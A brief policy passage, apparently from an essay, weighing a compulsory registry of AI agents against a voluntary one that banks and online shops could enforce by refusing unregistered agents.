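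A compulsory registry of every agent is the hardest traceability rule to justify. It would work only if websites around the world checked it, and the agents that investigators most want to find would not be in it. A voluntary registry could grow if banks and online shops began refusing unregistered agents to protect themselves from fraud, and investigators could then obtain its records without a new criminal law.
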